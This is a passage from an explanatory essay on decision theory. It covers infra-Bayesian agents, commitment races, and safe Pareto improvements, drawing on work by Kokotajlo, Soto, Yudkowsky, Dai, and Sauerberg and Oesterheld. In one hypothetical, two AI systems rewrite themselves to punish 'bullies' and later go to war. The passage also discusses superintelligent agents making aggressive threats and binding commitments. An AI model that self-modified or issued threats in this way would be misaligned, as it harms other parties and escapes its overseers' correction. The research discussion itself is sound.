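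An agent that stops exploring may continue to take one box because it never finds out that it would get more by taking both. A sounder remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies. Such an agent would get 5 during a trial of always taking both boxes and 10 during a trial of always taking one, so it would choose to take one. Bell and colleagues mention research on such estimates but say it isn't clear how practical they are.

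An agent that tests policies could also learn to pay Omega if each mugging used a new coin, because it would average about $4,950 a round by paying. It couldn't learn to pay in the mugging that uses a single toss, because if that toss landed tails, every payment would cost it $100 and it would never see a reward. Someone who thinks it should pay anyway has to appeal to the prior.

### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

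Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, tries to describe agents that learn while sticking to the plans they made. The agent's hypotheses may all be inaccurate, and its environment may respond to its policy. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. It ranks policies by their lowest expected value across the set.

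Ordinary updating can make an agent like this abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and two others, which are either both black or both yellow, and you have no idea how likely each is. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win $30. If it isn't, they tell you so, and you win $30 if you correctly guess whether it is red or black. If you plan to guess black, you win two times in three whatever the urn contains, so the plan is worth $20. If you plan to guess red and the other two balls are black, you win only one time in three, so that plan is worth $10 in the worst case. You therefore plan to guess black.

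Now you learn that the ball isn't yellow.

| Guess | Others black | Others yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, after ordinary updating | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Red, after ordinary updating | $10 | $30 | $10 |
| Black, after infra-Bayesian updating | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Red, after infra-Bayesian updating | $10 | $30 | $10 |

If you update in the ordinary way, you switch to red. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what it expected to win on a yellow ball, which is 2/3 × $30 = $20 if the others are yellow and nothing if they are black. It adds this to its estimates, so it still guesses black.

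Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first working implementation. Each member of the agent's set has the form (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is an amount added to the expected value. When the agent observes an event L, it replaces each member as follows:

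(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μL keeps only the part of μ in which L happens, and the term added to b is the return g that the agent expected from the outcomes L rules out. In the urn, b rises from 0 to $20 for the distribution in which the other balls are yellow. The agent then rescales the set so that a guaranteed return of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has value 1. If the set has only one member, the result is ordinary Bayesian updating.

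Before rescaling, this rule would favour paying Omega. After tails, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950, where the $5,000 comes from the heads branch, and refusing is worth 0. But if the agent has a single distribution for each policy and rescales each one separately, the $5,000 disappears and paying is worth −$100 again. To stay updateless, the agent has to rescale all the policies in the same way.

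Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking only the opaque box is worth 10 × α and always taking both is worth 11 − 10 × α. The agent switched to taking only the opaque box when α went above 0.55, as it should. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested how it scored policies, not whether it could learn.

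Another experiment did involve learning. The agent could pull one of two levers. One paid 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better lever also occasionally cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents did, and in one condition their estimate was badly wrong. Regret is how much less an agent could expect to earn than someone who knew the true world.

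| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without an accurate prior, but in safe worlds its regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. In another test, the chance of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, and would have done so however often the first gave a reward, because an adversary might have been setting the chances. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice. The Bayesian agents that did worse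 had started out certain of particular values. The program handles only small problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

Keeping the value of ruled-out branches also doesn't protect an agent from Lizard World. If the lizards' reward was large enough to decide the original plan, the agent keeps a record of it after finding itself on Earth and still refuses Omega. Demski compares this with traps in learning theory. An agent can't safely explore a world where one mistake might ruin it forever, so proofs that agents learn usually assume no such traps exist. He suggests that proofs about updateless agents may need to assume that no possible world can influence forever what the agent should do in another. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power might meet this condition automatically, because it can believe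 in only finitely many such influences at a time.

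## Whether updateless agents race to commit

Most of the predictors so far respond to the agent's policy without trying to make the agent respond to their own policies. When two agents each choose a policy and can find out about the other's, both may want to settle theirs first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a commitment race. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and will give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters more. So if one such agent commits before the other, it can largely dictate what the other does.

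### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If one throws out her steering wheel and the other sees it, he has to swerve to avoid a crash. Suppose each driver must decide beforehand whether to commit to going straight or to see what the other does and respond. Your payoff is listed first.

| | The other commits | The other looks |
|---|---|---|
| **You commit** | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
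| **You look** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If you give the other driver probability q of committing, then committing is worth −10q + (1 − q) = 1 − 11q and looking is worth −q. Committing is therefore better if q is below one tenth. At 5%, committing is worth 0.45 and looking −0.05. If each driver gives the other a 5% chance of committing, both commit and they crash.

| First driver's q | Second driver's q | Payoffs |
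|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0, 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 1, −1 |
| 5% | 5% | −10, −10 |

A 5% estimate may be reasonable. If one driver in twenty does commit, committers average 0.45, and two of them meet in only one game in 400. But if drivers copied whichever policy worked best, committing would spread until one driver in ten did it. Both policies would then average −0.1, and everyone would be worse off than if they all looked.

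Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, because an updateless agent's policy already covers every threat and offer it might meet. If the agent expected, when it became updateless, that many others would predict it and give in, its policy will include demands on them. If it expected others to have already bound themselves, its policy will include giving in to them. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

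Regardless of which agent commits earlier in time, an agent moves first in the relevant sense if the other takes its commitment into account, whether by seeing it or by working it out. An agent that thinks longer before settling on a policy would choose a better one, but it might also work out what the other has committed to and conclude that it should give in. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit sooner than would be best for both.

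In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. For example, suppose Alice and Bob are splitting $10 and Bob has no use for more than $5. Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains, so each gets $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Alice gets $6.67 and Bob $3.33. If Alice uses the second rule and Bob the first, they demand $11.67 between them, and each considers the other a bully.

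### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that this problem comes from a trade-off every agent faces. If your act depends on what you learn about the other driver, you can always respond well to him, but he can exploit this by committing. If it doesn't, he can't exploit you, but you may crash. You can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on everything you had learned.

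Which dependence is worth allowing depends on your prior. A driver should ignore what she sees if she puts q at 5%, but respond to it if she puts q at 20%. Soto saw no reason to expect agents with different priors to settle this trade-off in compatible ways. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent AI systems would end up equally updateless or easily avoid commitment races.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent afraid to learn. An updateless agent reacts to information as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. For example, a committed driver can look at the other car as much as she likes.

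Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated when he described updateless agents as scared of information. The trade-off is about which of its actions an agent lets depend on what it learns, which it has to decide beforehand using a prior that may be wrong. Yudkowsky is right that the drivers needn't avoid information, but two updateless drivers who both started at 5% will still crash, even though both will foresee it.

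Soto also considered which kind of agent would last longer. Committing to be aggressive is a large bet on the prior, and agents that avoid such bets might outlast those that make them, much as cautious gamblers outlast those who stake everything on good odds. But an agent that always responds to others might lose most of what it has to those who exploit it. He didn't know which effect would be stronger.

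### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks races to commit happen only between agents that would act foolishly when an opponent seems committed. Suppose you think an even split of $10 is fair, and someone demands $6 or you both get nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then averages a little less than $5, so they gain nothing over asking for the even split, and you still reach a deal most of the time.

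This would help Alice and Bob. If she demands $6.67 and he thinks $5 is fair, he can agree just under three quarters of the time. She then averages almost $5 and he almost $2.50. They still fail to reach a deal about one time in four, but that's much better than war every time.

Soto objected that the other player can try the same trick with standards of fairness. Alice could check which standard Bob uses and reject his offers more often the further it is from hers. If Bob expects this, he has a reason to adopt her standard. Yudkowsky answered that smart agents wouldn't reward an opponent for being one step more sophisticated, and that he would refuse to change his behavior for anyone who tried it. Soto replied that this is itself a view about fairness, and asked why most agents would share it.

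Bob's policy also deters only people who know about it before they commit. If Alice bound herself when she expected most people to give in, her commitment was reasonable by her own prior. Bob's refusals now cost both of them money and come too late to deter her.

### Whether a simple rule could solve it

Wei Dai wrote that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 with little progress, and that others seemed stuck in about the same place. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even informally. He thought it plausible that the solution was just for everyone to try to win the races as cleverly as they could, or a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

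Kokotajlo came to suspect that no simple rule like CDT, EDT or UDT does well when many different agents learn about one another and can make binding commitments. He thought most people might do better than the best such rule, though he hoped he was wrong. He suggested looking at other procedures. Under one, an agent would maximise expected utility but refuse any act that a separate test classified as letting itself be exploited. Under another, an agent would put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had worked out more bargaining theory. People have also inherited norms of fairness that discourage exploitation, and he expected advanced AI systems to handle these situations better than people do. Even so, he kept the problem among his main priorities.

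These are the judgements of a few people who have worked on the problem, and nobody has proved that a simple rule can't exist. But one of those people invented UDT and another invented FDT's predecessor, and neither claimed that his theory solves commitment races.

### Commitments that can come back

One proposed remedy, the boomerang protocol, gives people time to withdraw. They make their commitments through a shared system that records the time of each one, and the system follows these rules:

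1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, say one minute.
2. Before the minute is up, whoever made it submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals the decision afterwards.
3. The decision can depend on someone else's only if the other person's deadline came first.

Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel, and Bob throws out his a second later, before he has seen what she did. Alice then seals the decision to keep her commitment, and Bob seals the decision "withdraw unless Alice withdraws". She goes straight and he swerves, so they get 1 and −1 respectively instead of −10 each. The decisions have to be sealed because drivers would otherwise race to show that theirs was final. To enforce the secrecy, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment.

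A further rule allows them to bargain. Bob can propose that both cars stop, and offer to admit publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her a small sum. Alice can make her withdrawal depend on whether he follows through, even though his deadline is later than hers.

The protocol makes crashes less likely, but agents still race at the start because the first to commit has an advantage. Bob could also keep his commitment in the hope of frightening Alice. The protocol's designer points out that someone could announce a decision and pay a trusted agent to submit it under seal, which would make it credible too early. The protocol also has to be more attractive than every other way of making commitments. That is especially hard with updateless agents, because their policies bind them without any outside system. An agent that fixed its policy before it heard of the protocol will take part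 only if that policy has it do so.

### Programs that condition on each other

Agents that can read each other's code can make their commitments depend on each other's. Two copies of FairBot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. That game is symmetrical and mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, but in Chicken the two drivers prefer different outcomes.

Theorems about conditional commitments show that players can reach almost any outcome that gives each at least what they could guarantee alone. In the Chicken game above, a driver can guarantee −1 by looking, so the possible outcomes include Alice going straight while Bob swerves, the reverse, and a coin toss between the two. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that players may not be able to agree on one of these without agreeing about what would happen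 otherwise. If each driver expects that, without an agreement, they would go straight and the other would swerve, each expects to get 1, so neither wants a coin toss worth 0.

Alice might instead commit to going straight unless Bob has committed to going straight whatever she does. This avoids a crash, but if Bob reads her code, he will make that commitment. Knowing this, she might leave out the exception. When a commenter recommended conditional commitments, Kokotajlo replied that it takes time to think of the right exceptions, and that meanwhile you may discover that somebody will threaten you regardless and be tempted to make an exception for him.

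Another suggestion is to commit to a procedure in which an agent first agrees on the facts with each new partner and then applies a bargaining rule to them. This lets both sides learn before they settle anything, but they would still need to have chosen compatible rules, which Alice and Bob failed to do with their $10.

A driver could also wear a blindfold. The other driver then has less reason to throw out a steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver can't be influenced by seeing it on the road. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on your prior. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that advanced AI systems could avoid simulating each other until they had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between two commitments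 from turning into a disaster.

### Making conflict cheaper

Safe Pareto improvements leave the disagreement in place but reduce the harm it does. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. It is safe if it benefits someone and harms nobody however the players would have behaved without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, and its *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. In the original version, an agent adopts a "surrogate goal" so that people who want to threaten it will threaten something harmless instead.

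Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a form of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. She would never concede on her own, because swerving is always better for her. The players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal it at the same time. They bind themselves to act on the result as follows.

| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they actually do |
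|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Only player 2 "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives don't change. In both games, a player should dare if the chance that the other will dare is below one sixth. If they would have crashed in the original game, they will both write "dare" and lose 2 each instead of 9. Neither has to say what they think would have happened.

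A safe Pareto improvement has to leave incentives unchanged. Suppose the drivers in the first Chicken game agreed that if both had committed, they would pull over and get −1 each. Committing would then be worth 1 − 2q and looking −q, so each driver would do better to commit unless the other was certain to. Both would commit and get −1, whereas two drivers who looked would have got 0. CLR's researchers therefore ask that the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement not lead anyone to demand more.

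Payments between the drivers can't improve that first game, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total payoff, 0. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that players can nearly always gain by bringing in an outsider, unless their payoffs always have the same total. With payoffs in dollars, the drivers could write down their choices and agree that if both wrote "commit", neither would drive straight but each would pay the outsider $10. An outsider who thought this had a 1% chance of happening would pay each driver up to 10 cents beforehand. The drivers would then face their original payoffs plus a few cents, without ever crashing.

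Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, their additions made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did, and that payments between players helped the most. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for finding improvements in some settings and shows that in others, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone who chooses which game two friends will play without knowing how they will play it.

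These results assume that people play games with the same structure in the same way, and that the players can bind themselves jointly before they start. A driver who has thrown out her steering wheel can't join such an agreement, but an updateless agent can if its policy allows it, so it matters whether its prior gave any weight to these agreements. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, followed by a research agenda in April. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, explains how to test AI models for behaviour that would rule out such improvements.

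### Whether updatelessness is to blame

The Chicken calculation doesn't involve updatelessness, so an agent that updates will also throw out its steering wheel if it puts q at 5%. In 1984 Derek Parfit described self-interested people who aren't updateless but can see one another's dispositions. One of them benefits from becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and the others benefit from becoming threat-ignorers. If a threat-fulfiller forgets that he is dealing with a threat-ignorer and threatens to blow up their island over a coconut, everyone dies. Parfit thought it could be rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat.

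An agent that can't commit never crashes this way, but it gets −1 against any agent that can. The race is therefore a problem for every agent that can commit and expects others to respond.

Updatelessness does make commitment easier, because an updateless driver's policy alone commits her, while an updating driver has to throw away her steering wheel or sign a contract. But the updateless driver can't recover by noticing that her prior was wrong unless she is open-minded in Macé and colleagues' sense.

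However, a commenter argued that an updateless agent doesn't need to hurry, because when a threat arrives it can work out what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand and do that. Kokotajlo replied that this depends on how much of its present knowledge the agent gives its earlier self. The earlier self may decide to give in if it knows the threat is coming, or make foolish commitments if it knows too little. The commenter's answer works fairly well for an agent that is updateless only about observations. But an agent that is also updateless about calculations must trust an early stage of its own thinking, and the race pushes it to choose a very early one. The race is therefore a stronger objection to logical updatelessness than to empirical updatelessness.

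Updateless agents may also have a way out of the race that causal decision theorists lack. Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability c that the other driver is running essentially the same calculation and will do whatever she does, and that otherwise he commits with probability 5%. Committing is then worth −10c + 0.45 × (1 − c), and looking is worth −0.05 × (1 − c), so she should look if c is more than 1/21, about 5%. Dai recalled a similar remark from a 2009 discussion, that agents who reason alike can't all gain by thinking less than their opponents. He thought this might offer a way out, but found it an awkward basis for deciding how long an AI should think before committing. The driver would also need a way to estimate c, which neither UDT nor FDT provides.
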